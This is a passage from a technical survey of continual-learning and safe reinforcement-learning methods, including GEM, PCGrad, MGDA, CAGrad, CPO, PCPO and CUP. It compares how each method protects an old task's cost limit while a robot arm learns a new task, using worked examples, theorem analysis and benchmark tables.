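This is a small quadratic program with one unknown per old task. For the largest network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained, it has at most 19 unknowns instead of 1,109,240. Anyone who implements GEM from the papers should check the sign of the matrix of old gradients, because the original paper and the later A-GEM paper both define it with a minus in front. Taken literally, their formulas remove the part of $g_{\text{new}}$ that agrees with an old task and keep the part that conflicts. The version above follows from the constraint itself.

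Solving the small optimization problem takes little compute, but GEM also needs a fresh gradient for every old task at every update. On two sequences of handwritten-digit tasks, training took 77 and 135 seconds, against 11 seconds for plain sequential training. GEM's accuracy was good by the standards of the time. After one pass through 20 tasks of rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured an average accuracy of 86% for GEM and 53% for plain training. With five passes per task, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 40 points under plain training and by 2 points under GEM. On a sequence of object-recognition tasks, increasing the memory from 200 stored images to 5,120 raised GEM's accuracy from 49% to 65%.

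Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks, computes its average gradient, and uses that gradient in place of $g_{\text{cost}}$ in the closed form above. It needs only one extra gradient per update and memory for one extra vector, regardless of the number of old tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues report that A-GEM ran orders of magnitude faster than GEM and matched or exceeded its accuracy on image classification. In later robot-arm experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, however, A-GEM barely reduced forgetting.

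### The same update as a weighted sum

The projected update $(2,2)$ equals $g_{\text{new}} + 2\,g_{\text{cost}}$, which is the gradient of $J_R^{\text{new}} - 2 J_C^{\text{old}}$. So at this point in training, projecting the gradient and penalising the cost with a coefficient of 2 are the same thing. The coefficient is

$$\lambda_t = \max\!\left(0,\; -\frac{g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}}}{|g_{\text{cost}}|^2}\right),$$

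and the projection recomputes it at every step. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) presents A-GEM in this way, as a pair of importance weights on the new loss and the loss on stored examples. A fixed coefficient would be right only where it happened to match. With a coefficient of 1 the update is $(3,1)$, which raises the cost. With 3 it is $(1,3)$, which lowers the cost by 2 but raises the reward by only 4.

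The Lagrangian method for constrained problems also adapts this coefficient. It usually follows a rule such as $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \beta(J_C - \ell))$, with a small $\beta$, so the coefficient grows while the cost is over the limit and shrinks while the cost is under it. At the best permitted policy with an active limit, where $g_{\text{new}} = -\lambda g_{\text{cost}}$, the projection's coefficient equals the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Elsewhere the two can differ, because the multiplier depends on the level of the cost and its history, while the projection's coefficient depends only on the current gradients. A Lagrangian method may let the cost overshoot before the multiplier has grown enough to reduce it. Projection acts from the first conflicting step, but its formula has no term that lowers a cost already over the limit.

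Projection also doesn't use slack in the cost limit. In the earlier example, the new reward is $-(x-2)^2 - y^2$, the old cost is $x^2 + y^2$, and the limit is 1. Training starts at $(0,1)$, where the gradients agree, and heads straight for $(2,0)$. The cost falls to 0.8 at $(0.4, 0.8)$, after which the gradients conflict. Projection then holds the cost at 0.8 and moves around the circle to $(0.89, 0)$, where the reward is -1.22. The best permitted policy, at $(1,0)$, has a reward of -1. When projected steps are small, the old cost can't rise again after it falls, even if the fall was accidental.

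Both problems have the same repair, which is to require $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d \ge \varphi$ instead of $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d \ge 0$. The coefficient becomes

$$\lambda_t = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\varphi - g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}}}{|g_{\text{cost}}|^2}\right).$$

With $\varphi = 1$, the weight on the cost gradient rises from 2 to 2.5 in the two-vector example, and the update $(1.5, 2.5)$ lowers the cost by 1 while raising the reward by 6. (A negative $\varphi$ would let the update use some slack by raising the cost.) *Text2Data* (2024) uses this approach, taken from Gong and Liu's work on dynamic barriers, to fine-tune a data generator under a ceiling on a second loss. If that loss is over the ceiling, lowering it takes priority, and the main objective improves only as far as this allows. GEM uses a cruder version, in which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add a small constant to the weights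 $v_k$. A constant of 0.5 would also give $(1.5, 2.5)$ in the two-vector example.

Even if every projection is a weighted sum, projecting might still have an advantage over training on the sum of the old and new objectives, because it could affect performance during training. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence and, at each stage, gave it all the data from every task so far. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply whenever a new task arrived, and then recovered. For a retained safety constraint, a similar temporary drop could mean a period of real violations, even if the final policy were fine. Hess and colleagues expected that applying GEM's projection to the joint loss would shrink the drop, but their pre-registered experiments showed no clear and consistent benefit.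 The experiments concerned classification accuracy rather than cost limits, but they are a reason not to assume that projection will reduce temporary violations.

### Projecting both gradients

GEM changes only the new gradient. PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, also changes the others. For each task in turn it goes through the remaining tasks in random order, removes the conflicting component wherever the inner product is negative, and then adds up the results. In the example, the reward gradient becomes $(2,2)$, as before. The cost gradient becomes

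$$(-1,1) + \tfrac{4}{16}(4,0) = (0,1),$$

and the sum is $(2,3)$. The reward rises by 8, as it does with one-sided projection, because the added $(0,1)$ is at right angles to $g_{\text{new}}$. The cost now falls by 1. PCGrad has no settings of its own to tune, but it needs a separate gradient for every task and compares them pair by pair.

Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad for joint training. They point out that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own there, since the average gradient is still the correct direction for improving the average objective. They attribute the harm to a combination of conflict, a large difference in length between the gradients, and high curvature, which makes a step help the dominant task less and damage the other more than the gradients indicate. Conflict is a more serious problem when the old cost is a constraint that must still hold, because a larger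 gain in reward elsewhere doesn't make up for a rise in that cost.

The two main theorems about PCGrad cover two tasks with exact gradients. The first assumes convex losses and a step size of at most $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the total loss changes. Under those conditions, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the cosine between the two task gradients is -1. Yu and colleagues argue that the second outcome is a problem only in theory, because noisy gradients will rarely be exactly opposed. With a retained constraint, that outcome could be desirable, because the best permitted policy under an active limit is also a point with cosine -1. However, there are usually many such points, and at most of them the cost is above or below the limit.

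The second theorem gives sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to reach a lower total loss than one plain step. The gradients must conflict strongly relative to their difference in length, the curvature must be high, and the step must be large. The first condition is that the cosine be no higher than $-\Phi$, where

$$\Phi = \frac{2|g_1||g_2|}{|g_1|^2 + |g_2|^2} .$$

For $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, $\Phi$ is 0.63, so a cosine of -0.71 passes. The curvature condition can hold only if

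$$\xi = (1-\cos^2)\,\frac{|g_1 - g_2|^2}{|g_1 + g_2|^2}$$

is at most 1, and here it is $0.5 \times 26/10 = 1.3$. So the theorem promises nothing in this case. It also asks for a step size of at least $2/L$, twice the largest that the convergence theorem allows, so no fixed step size comes with both guarantees. And neither theorem concerns the old cost by itself. They describe the total loss, which can fall while the cost rises.

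### The shortest combination

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, looks for an update that improves every objective at once. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It takes all weighted averages of the gradients and picks the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Bigl|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Bigr|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

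If the shortest average is not zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, the parameters are at a Pareto stationary point, which means that no direction improves all of the objectives to first order. For two gradients, the weight on the first is

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)^\top g_2}{|g_1 - g_2|^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example this is $6/26 = 0.23$, and the update is about $(0.15, 0.77)$. It raises the reward by 0.62 and lowers the cost by 0.62. Whenever both weights are positive, MGDA improves the two objectives by equal amounts like this.

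Improving both objectives by equal amounts can be a poor compromise, because the amounts depend on the units. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, $g_{\text{new}}$ becomes $(40, 0)$ and the MGDA update becomes about $(0.02, 0.98)$. Progress on the new task, measured in the original units, falls to less than a sixth of what it was. Quinton and Rey (2024) also note in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* that MGDA's update shrinks to zero when any one gradient does. An arm that never collides has $g_{\text{cost}} = 0$, so MGDA would not learn the drawer task at all. A batch that happens to contain no collisions can also produce a zero update. In both cases, one-sided projection and PCGrad would leave $g_{\text{new}}$ unchanged.

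For more than two tasks, Sener and Koltun find the weights with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an iterative method that needs only the table of inner products between gradients. This step is fast, but computing the gradients takes one backward pass per task. For networks in which all tasks share an encoder, they therefore propose a shortcut that uses the gradients with respect to the encoder's output and needs only one backward pass. The shortcut suits their setting, in which every input has a label for every task. But a sorting task and a drawer task have different inputs, so their gradients with respect to the encoder's outputs occupy different coordinates. The inner product between these gradients is zero even when the two tasks would change the shared weights in opposite directions.

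### Staying near the average

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, object that PCGrad and MGDA may stop at any Pareto stationary point, with no control over which. Their rule, CAGrad, starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and searches a ball around it for the update that does most for the worst-served objective:

$$\max_d \min_i \; g_i^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d - g_0| \le c\,|g_0| .$$

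The setting $c$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is ordinary gradient descent on the average, and as $c$ grows very large the direction approaches MGDA's. As with GEM, the search over millions of parameters reduces to a search over one weight per task. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative, sum to 1, and minimise $g_w^\top g_0 + c\,|g_0||g_w|$, where $g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$. The update is then

$$d = g_0 + c\,|g_0|\,\frac{g_w}{|g_w|} .$$

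In the example, the average is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which has length 1.58. With $c = 0.5$, all the weight goes to the cost, and CAGrad moves 0.79 from the average along $g_{\text{cost}}$. The resulting update is about $(0.94, 1.06)$, which raises the reward by 3.76 and lowers the cost by 0.12. When $c$ is below 0.447, the ball is too small to contain an update that keeps the cost from rising. This threshold is minus the cosine between $g_0$ and $g_{\text{cost}}$, so it changes during training. Liu and colleagues chose $c$ by average training loss, using 0.4 for one image dataset and 0.2 for another.

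The updates have different lengths, so the table compares steps of length 1.

| Rule | Update | Reward change | Cost change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gradient alone | (4, 0) | +4.00 | +1.00 |
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +3.79 | +0.63 |
| One-sided projection (GEM, A-GEM) | (2, 2) | +2.83 | 0 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | +2.66 | -0.08 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +2.22 | -0.28 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.78 | -0.78 |

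CAGrad has the most definite convergence guarantee. For smooth losses, $c < 1$ and a small enough step size, Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point of the average loss. This is an advantage in joint training, but it doesn't ensure that the old cost stays within its limit. Ordinary gradient descent on an equally weighted sum also moves toward such a point. In the example with old cost $x^2 + y^2$, CAGrad ends at $(1,0)$, where the cost is 1, which is twice the permitted cost if the limit is 0.5. Liu and colleagues mention that $g_0$ could be the gradient of some other objective, but leave that for future work.

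### What the joint-training results were

PCGrad and CAGrad became known partly through their results on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. Its MT10 version has 10 tasks and its MT50 version has 50. Yu and colleagues combined PCGrad with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and reported that the combination solved all of MT10 and about 70% of MT50. A single SAC policy trained on all the tasks without PCGrad learned fewer than half. Separate policies for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

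A year later, Liu and colleagues reported a success rate of only 72% for PCGrad on MT10 and 50% on MT50. CAGrad reached 83% and 52%, and training a separate agent for each task reached 90% and 74%. A faster version of CAGrad, which computes separate gradients for only 4 or 8 randomly chosen tasks per update, came within two points of the full version and ran two to five times as fast as PCGrad. On MT50 all the gradient methods were within about two standard errors of each other, so the evidence that CAGrad outperforms PCGrad comes mainly from MT10.

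Later papers cast doubt on such comparisons. *Meta-World+* (2025) retested PCGrad and four other methods with two versions of the benchmark's reward functions, and on MT10 every method did better with the second version. Results from papers that used different versions are therefore not comparable. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that adding the losses, with the usual regularisation and stabilisation from single-task training, matched or beat the special optimizers in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of these optimizers work partly as regularisers.

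These Meta-World comparisons measured average success on tasks that trained together, which a method can improve while one task gets worse. None of them measured an old cost that had to stay under a limit.

### Priority for the old cost

PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad are symmetric rules, so swapping the labels on the two gradients would not change the update. In one-sided projection, the old cost restricts the new reward but not the reverse. For a safety limit, this difference matters more than the geometry of any particular update.

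With two objectives and exact gradients, the symmetry of PCGrad and MGDA does no immediate harm, since neither raises the cost to first order and both usually lower it. But lowering the cost is only useful until it reaches the limit. If the arm is already well under its limit, reducing the collision rate further wastes effort that could go to the drawers. If the arm is over its limit, an update that improves both objectives equally may lower the cost much too slowly. A symmetric rule makes the same update in either case, because its formula includes neither the limit nor the current cost.

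The convergence theory has the same gap. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves that, for smooth objectives, training approaches Pareto stationarity at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ if every update is a weighted average of the gradients and has no negative inner product with any of them. This rate is in general the best possible. The paper extends the result to updates made by projecting a weighted average onto the set of non-conflicting directions. This includes GEM's update, because $g_{\text{new}}$ is a weighted average with all of the weight on one task. The guarantee therefore covers MGDA, GEM and, after rescaling its update, PCGrad with two objectives. But in the example with old cost $x^2 + y^2$, every point on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ is Pareto stationary, so the theorem is consistent with training stopping at any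 old cost from 0 to 4.

One-sided projection and CAGrad also respond differently to reward scale. If we multiply the reward by 10 again, so that $g_{\text{new}}$ is $(40,0)$, one-sided projection gives $(20,20)$ and the old cost still doesn't change to first order. CAGrad with $c = 0.5$, which lowered the cost slightly before the scaling, now raises it by 5.2. Reward scales are often arbitrary, and a developer may change one for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A strong advantage of one-sided projection is that such a change can't leave a protected limit unprotected.

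In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) treat an agent's multiple rewards as equals but give priority to its multiple cost limits. While the policy meets every limit at least approximately, their method makes a conflict-averse update among the rewards. When the policy breaks a limit, the method ignores the rewards and updates the policy to lower that cost. The method needs a current estimate of every cost, which an engineer may not have for an old task.

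### Several old limits at once

When a network has several old cost limits to keep, A-GEM's averaging can hide a conflict with one of them. Suppose a second old cost falls fastest along $(3,1)$. The average of $(-1,1)$ and $(3,1)$ is $(1,1)$, which doesn't conflict with $g_{\text{new}}$, so A-GEM takes the step $(4,0)$ unchanged and the first cost rises by 4. GEM checks each cost separately and gives $(2,2)$. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM better protects the worst-off task, while A-GEM protects the average. GEM is the better fit when the limits cover different dangers, such as spills and collisions, because reducing one doesn't make up for increasing the other.

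Removing conflicts one at a time can also fail. Suppose instead that the second cost falls fastest along $(0,-1)$. Projecting $g_{\text{new}}$ against the first cost gives $(2,2)$, which raises the second cost. Projecting $(2,2)$ against the second cost gives $(2,0)$, which raises the first cost again. PCGrad projects one at a time in this way, and in this example its final sum raises at least one of the two costs whatever order it uses.

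In this case, no direction raises the reward without raising at least one of the two costs, so GEM and MGDA both return a zero update. If both costs are at their limits, stopping is correct, because to first order the new task can improve only by breaking one of those limits. If there is slack, stopping is premature, and a negative $\varphi$ for each cost would let training continue.

The conditions can also contradict each other. If one cost falls fastest along $(-1,1)$ and another along $(1,-1)$, then to first order every step that lowers one raises the other. When a policy exceeds both limits, an optimization problem that requires both costs to fall therefore has no solution. The method in *Safe and Balanced* would pick either exceeded limit and try to lower that cost, even though the other cost rises. An engineer who cares which limit is met first has to rank them in advance.

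## Projecting the policy onto the cost limit

PCGrad and A-GEM correct an update whenever the gradients conflict, even if the cost is far below its limit. Other methods predict the next policy's cost and correct the update only if the predicted cost exceeds the limit. These methods come from single-task safe reinforcement learning, where the reward and the cost belong to the same task.

### Using up the slack

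Let $\sigma$ be the slack and $\eta$ the step size. To first order, the next policy stays within the limit if $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d \ge -\sigma/\eta$. This is the earlier condition $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d \ge \varphi$ with $\varphi = -\sigma/\eta$. The coefficient on $g_{\text{cost}}$ is therefore again $(\varphi - g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}})/|g_{\text{cost}}|^2$, or zero if that is negative. When the slack is zero, $\varphi = 0$ and the rule is the one-sided projection of GEM and A-GEM.

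With $g_{\text{new}} = (4,0)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$ again, a step size of 0.1 and a slack of 3, an uncorrected step raises the reward by 1.6 and the cost by 0.4. Training can take seven of these steps, which leaves a slack of 0.2, but an eighth would exceed the limit. At the eighth step, $\varphi$ is $-2$ and the coefficient is $(-2+4)/2 = 1$, so the update is $(3,1)$. It raises the reward by 1.2 and the cost by 0.2, which uses up the slack, and every later update is $(2,2)$. If the gradients stay the same, the reward rises by 12.4 over the eight steps, compared with 6.4 under one-sided projection from the start.

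The eighth step is also the sum of two moves. The first is the full step to $(0.4, 0)$, which would put the cost 0.2 over the limit. The second is the shortest move back to the limit. For a predicted excess $v$, that move is $v\,g_{\text{cost}}/|g_{\text{cost}}|^2$, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) show in *CSPO*. Here it is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, so the total is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the same step as before.

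Once the policy has used all the slack and is at the limit, any error in the estimated cost or its gradient can cause a violation, so an engineer may want to set the limit a little below the highest tolerable cost.

### CPO and PCPO

Achiam and colleagues' CPO also restricts how far one update may change the policy. It measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, the average KL divergence is about $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which says how strongly a small change in each direction alters the policy's outputs. CPO approximately solves

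$$\max_\Delta \; g_{\text{new}}^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad -g_{\text{cost}}^\top \Delta \le \sigma, \quad \Delta^\top F \Delta \le r^2 .$$

To compare CPO with projection, let $F$ be the identity matrix and $r = 0.4$, the length of the full step above. With a slack of 0.2, CPO's step is about $(0.365, 0.165)$. It uses the same slack as the projected step, $(0.3, 0.1)$, but raises the reward by 1.46 instead of 1.2, because CPO maximizes the reward among permitted steps rather than minimizing the distance to the full step.

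If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes the largest permitted step towards lower cost. With an excess of 1 in the example, this moves the policy 0.4 along $g_{\text{cost}}$ and lowers the cost by 0.57.

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), from 2020, instead takes the best reward step within the KL restriction and then moves to the nearest point that meets the linearised cost limit. In the example, this gives $(0.3, 0.1)$. If the cost starts 1 above its limit, the step is $(-0.3, 0.7)$, which would return the cost to its limit in one step if the linear approximation held. But this step is almost twice as long as the KL restriction allows, so the approximation may be poor.

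PCPO can measure "nearest" by either ordinary distance or $F$, and the choice affects where training stops. At the best permitted policy, $g_{\text{new}} = -\lambda g_{\text{cost}}$, and the reward step goes along $F^{-1}g_{\text{new}}$. A correction that also uses $F$ cancels this step. Under ordinary distance, the correction goes along $g_{\text{cost}}$, which is generally not parallel to the reward step, so the two moves don't cancel and training drifts away from that policy.

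### What CUP estimates

CPO and PCPO both need products with the inverse of $F$ at every update, which take a lot of computation for large networks. Both methods also approximate the cost linearly and the KL divergence quadratically. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP, which keeps PCPO's two steps but needs only ordinary gradients.

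CUP has to predict how a change of policy would affect the total cost without running the new policy. It starts from the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with what the current policy would incur there on average. To estimate it, CUP uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Suppose a critic $V_C(s)$ predicts the future cost from each state. Its prediction error at step $t$ is

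$$\delta_t = c_{t+1} + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t),$$

where $c_{t+1}$ is the cost that follows the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. GAE adds up the errors from step $t$ onwards:

$$\hat A_C(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{j\ge 0} (\gamma\kappa)^j\, \delta_{t+j}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1 .$$

Researchers usually write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$, but $\lambda$ already denotes a multiplier here. At $\kappa = 0$ the estimate uses only the first error, so it has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. At $\kappa = 1$ the sum reduces to the observed future cost minus $V_C(s_t)$, which is noisy but relies less on the critic. Implementations often use a value near 0.95.

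The surrogate, CUP's stand-in for the true cost of a candidate policy $\pi$, is

$$S_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1-\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] + \beta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\bigl[D(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\bigr]} ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets a safety margin. The surrogate takes its states from the current policy and only its actions from the candidate, so it needs no new episodes.

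The surrogate can underestimate a new policy's cost. Suppose the sorting arm reaches over a shelf in 10% of episodes and, when it does, knocks something off 10% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.01. A new policy raises both probabilities to 30%, so its true cost is 0.09. Without discounting or a margin, and with $\kappa = 0$, the surrogate is $0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05$. It includes the separate effects of more frequent reaching and clumsier movement, but doesn't account for the clumsier movement happening over the shelf three times as often. The margin $\beta$ is meant to cover this error, which grows as the policies become more different.

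### Improve, then project

In the first step, CUP finds an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$ that improves the reward and ignores the cost:

$$\pi_{k+1/2} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_k}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\, A_R(s,a)\right] - \alpha\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\bigl[D(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\bigr]} .$$

$A_R$ is the reward advantage, and $\alpha$ penalises large changes. The second step finds the closest policy to $\pi_{k+1/2}$ whose predicted cost is within the limit:

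$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\bigl[D(\pi_{k+1/2},\pi)[s]\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_C(\pi) \le \ell .$$

If the intermediate policy already meets the limit, the projection does not change it. The agent never has to act with the intermediate policy, so a violation at that stage causes no harm.

Yang and colleagues' practical algorithm differs from these equations. For the first step it uses the clipped objective of PPO. This objective stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%. For the second step it adds the cost to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ and minimises

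$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(\pi_{k+1/2},\pi)\bigr] + \lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\,\hat A_C(s,a)\right]$$

by ordinary gradient steps. The margin term with $\beta$ no longer appears in the pseudocode. The multiplier follows the same rule as in the Lagrangian method, using the measured cost of the current policy.

An exact projection would choose the multiplier from the predicted cost of the next policy. CUP uses the current policy's cost instead, which Yang and colleagues justify because successive policies are close. CUP can therefore overshoot the limit, as a Lagrangian method does. With squared distance in place of the KL divergence, the projection in the two-vector example moves the policy by $\lambda g_{\text{cost}}$. The eighth step needs $\lambda = 0.1$, but the multiplier is still zero because the policy has been under its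 limit. If the multiplier's step size is 0.01 and the gradients stay the same, the cost rises to about 2.8 above the limit before it begins to fall. A larger step size would lower this peak but could make training less stable when the measured cost is noisy.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues' paper bounds the loss of reward and the excess cost in one update:

$$J_R(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J_R(\pi_k) - \alpha K_R\sqrt{\chi}, \qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le \ell + \beta K_C\sqrt{\chi} .$$

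Here $\chi$ is the average KL divergence between $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{k+1/2}$. The constants $K_R$ and $K_C$ depend on the discount factor, on $\kappa$, on the number of states and on the critics' largest average one-step error, $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that training solves the problems in both steps exactly and that some policy satisfies the projection's constraint.

The reward bound also holds only if the current policy already meets the limit. Suppose a policy has the highest possible reward but exceeds the limit. The improvement step changes nothing, so $\chi$ is zero and the bound would rule out any loss of reward. But the projection has to reduce the reward to lower the cost.

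The cost bound cannot hold as printed for every $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero would guarantee that no update exceeds the limit, but it only removes the safety margin. In the shelf example with a limit of 0.05, the surrogate would accept the new policy although its true cost is 0.09. Yang and colleagues' earlier propositions lead to a more plausible bound,

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le \ell + (K_C - \beta)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(\pi_k,\pi_{k+1})\bigr]} ,$$

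in which a larger margin makes the policy safer and $\beta \ge K_C$ rules out a violation.

A margin that large would be impractical. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.95$ and 1,000 states, $K_C$ is about 660,000 times $\varepsilon$. Even if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0001, the bound without a margin allows an excess of 66. The constant grows in proportion to the number of states, so it is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. At $\kappa = 0$, the bound reduces to CPO's and no longer depends on the number of states, and the same calculation gives an excess of 1.4. Extending the theory to GAE therefore made the guarantee much weaker. *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the paper, claimed a tighter bound than CPO's, with the number of states in the denominator. The later version has it in the numerator and claims only that CPO's bound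 is a special case.

### Benchmark results

The case for CUP must therefore rest on experiments. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots on five tasks, with ten random seeds each, and averaged the results over the last 500 iterations. They compared CUP with CPO, PCPO, two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, another first-order method that uses projection. The table lists reward, then cost, and omits one of the Lagrangian methods, which earned less reward than CUP on every task.

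| Task | Limit | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,744 / 99.1 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,012 / 112.5 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 91 / 174.8 |
| Hopper | 83 | 2,026 / 80.0 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 1,010 / 83.3 | 876 / 76.6 | 215 / 36.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 35.6 / 54.9 | 18.8 / 42.1 | 37.7 / 74.4 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 1,067 / 19.9 | 543 / 20.0 | 322 / 22.9 | 327 / 26.1 | 962 / 48.7 |
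| Humanoid Circle | 50 | 769 / 48.2 | 713 / 47.7 | 243 / 41.2 | 238 / 43.6 | 525 / 50.8 |

CUP was the only method to keep its average cost within the limit on all five tasks, and it earned the most reward on four of them. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian and PCPO earned more reward, but at two to three times the permitted cost. Yang and colleagues report that CUP learned stably on Swimmer at cost limits from 10 to 30. They also ran it on navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with only three seeds.

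CUP has since been a baseline for other methods, including Gu and colleagues' PCRPO. Belouadah and colleagues compared it with their own method, CSPO, and ten others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million time steps per run. CUP did much worse in these tests. On Ant, its reward was 2,840 at a cost of 26.6, compared with 3,134 at 24.3 for PPO-Lagrangian and 3,056 at 19.6 for CPO. On PointButton, where a robot must reach the right button without entering unsafe areas, CUP's reward was 3.6 at a cost of 30.1, compared with 9.1 at 24.1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

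Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long each method took to get back under the limit after a violation. On Ant, CUP took 21 epochs on average, or about 430,000 time steps, compared with 14 epochs for PPO-Lagrangian and 5 for CSPO. CUP was slower than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks and slower than CSPO on all of them. It did best on Humanoid, where it had 36 violations, the fewest of the six methods in this part of the comparison.

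CSPO recovers faster because it adds the shortest-move correction to a slowly changing multiplier. When the policy exceeds the cost limit by $v$, the effective multiplier immediately rises by a fraction of $v/|g_{\text{cost}}|^2$. The correction depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge may be noisy when costs are sparse.

The CSPO researchers worked independently of the team behind CUP, but they were comparing it with their own method. They chose CSPO's correction strength separately for locomotion and navigation. They also gave CUP a multiplier learning rate of 0.01, against 0.035 for CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which may account for some of its slow recovery. FOCOPS had the same low rate and was also slower than PPO-Lagrangian on six tasks. The two studies show that an engineer can't count on CUP to keep costs within a limit without tuning,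 but they used different limits and settings, so they don't show which method is better in general.

### Protecting an old task's limit

In both studies, each policy trained on one fixed task, so CUP could get all its data by running the current policy in the current environment. If engineers used CUP unchanged to train on the drawers, it would, like CPO, place no limit on collisions during sorting.

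To protect the sorting limit, the projection needs states from both tasks. It should stay close to the improved policy on drawer states, in order to keep what the arm has just learned, while limiting the predicted cost on sorting states:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{new}}\bigl[D(\pi_{k+1/2},\pi)[s]\bigr] \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$J_C^{\text{old}}(\pi_k) + \frac{1-\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{old},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C^{\text{old}}(s,a)\bigr] + \beta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{old}}\bigl[D(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\bigr]} \le \ell_{\text{old}} .$$

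The margin has to be computed on sorting states because a small policy change on drawer states doesn't guarantee a small change on sorting states. PPO's clipping has the same weakness because it only uses actions from the current batch. It can limit how much the arm's behavior changes at the drawers while the same weight update greatly alters how the arm sorts. If drawer-opening has its own cost limit, that limit needs a second constraint and a second multiplier.

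Estimating these quantities by running the old task at every update may take many episodes. If the cost of a sorting episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 25 episodes has a standard error of 6, which is too imprecise to manage a slack of 5.

Engineers who can't run the old task could save its states and a trusted cost critic that predicts future cost for any state and action. The bound behind CUP holds for any two policies, so $\pi_0$, the policy at the end of the old training, can replace $\pi_k$ in the constraint. The saved states, cost and advantages describe $\pi_0$, so they don't become outdated. But the margin must cover the whole distance from $\pi_0$ instead of a single update. As drawer training continues, the margin uses up the slack and eventually keeps the arm close to its original sorting behaviour, even where a change would be harmless. With a smaller margin,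 errors like those in the shelf example can accumulate unnoticed.

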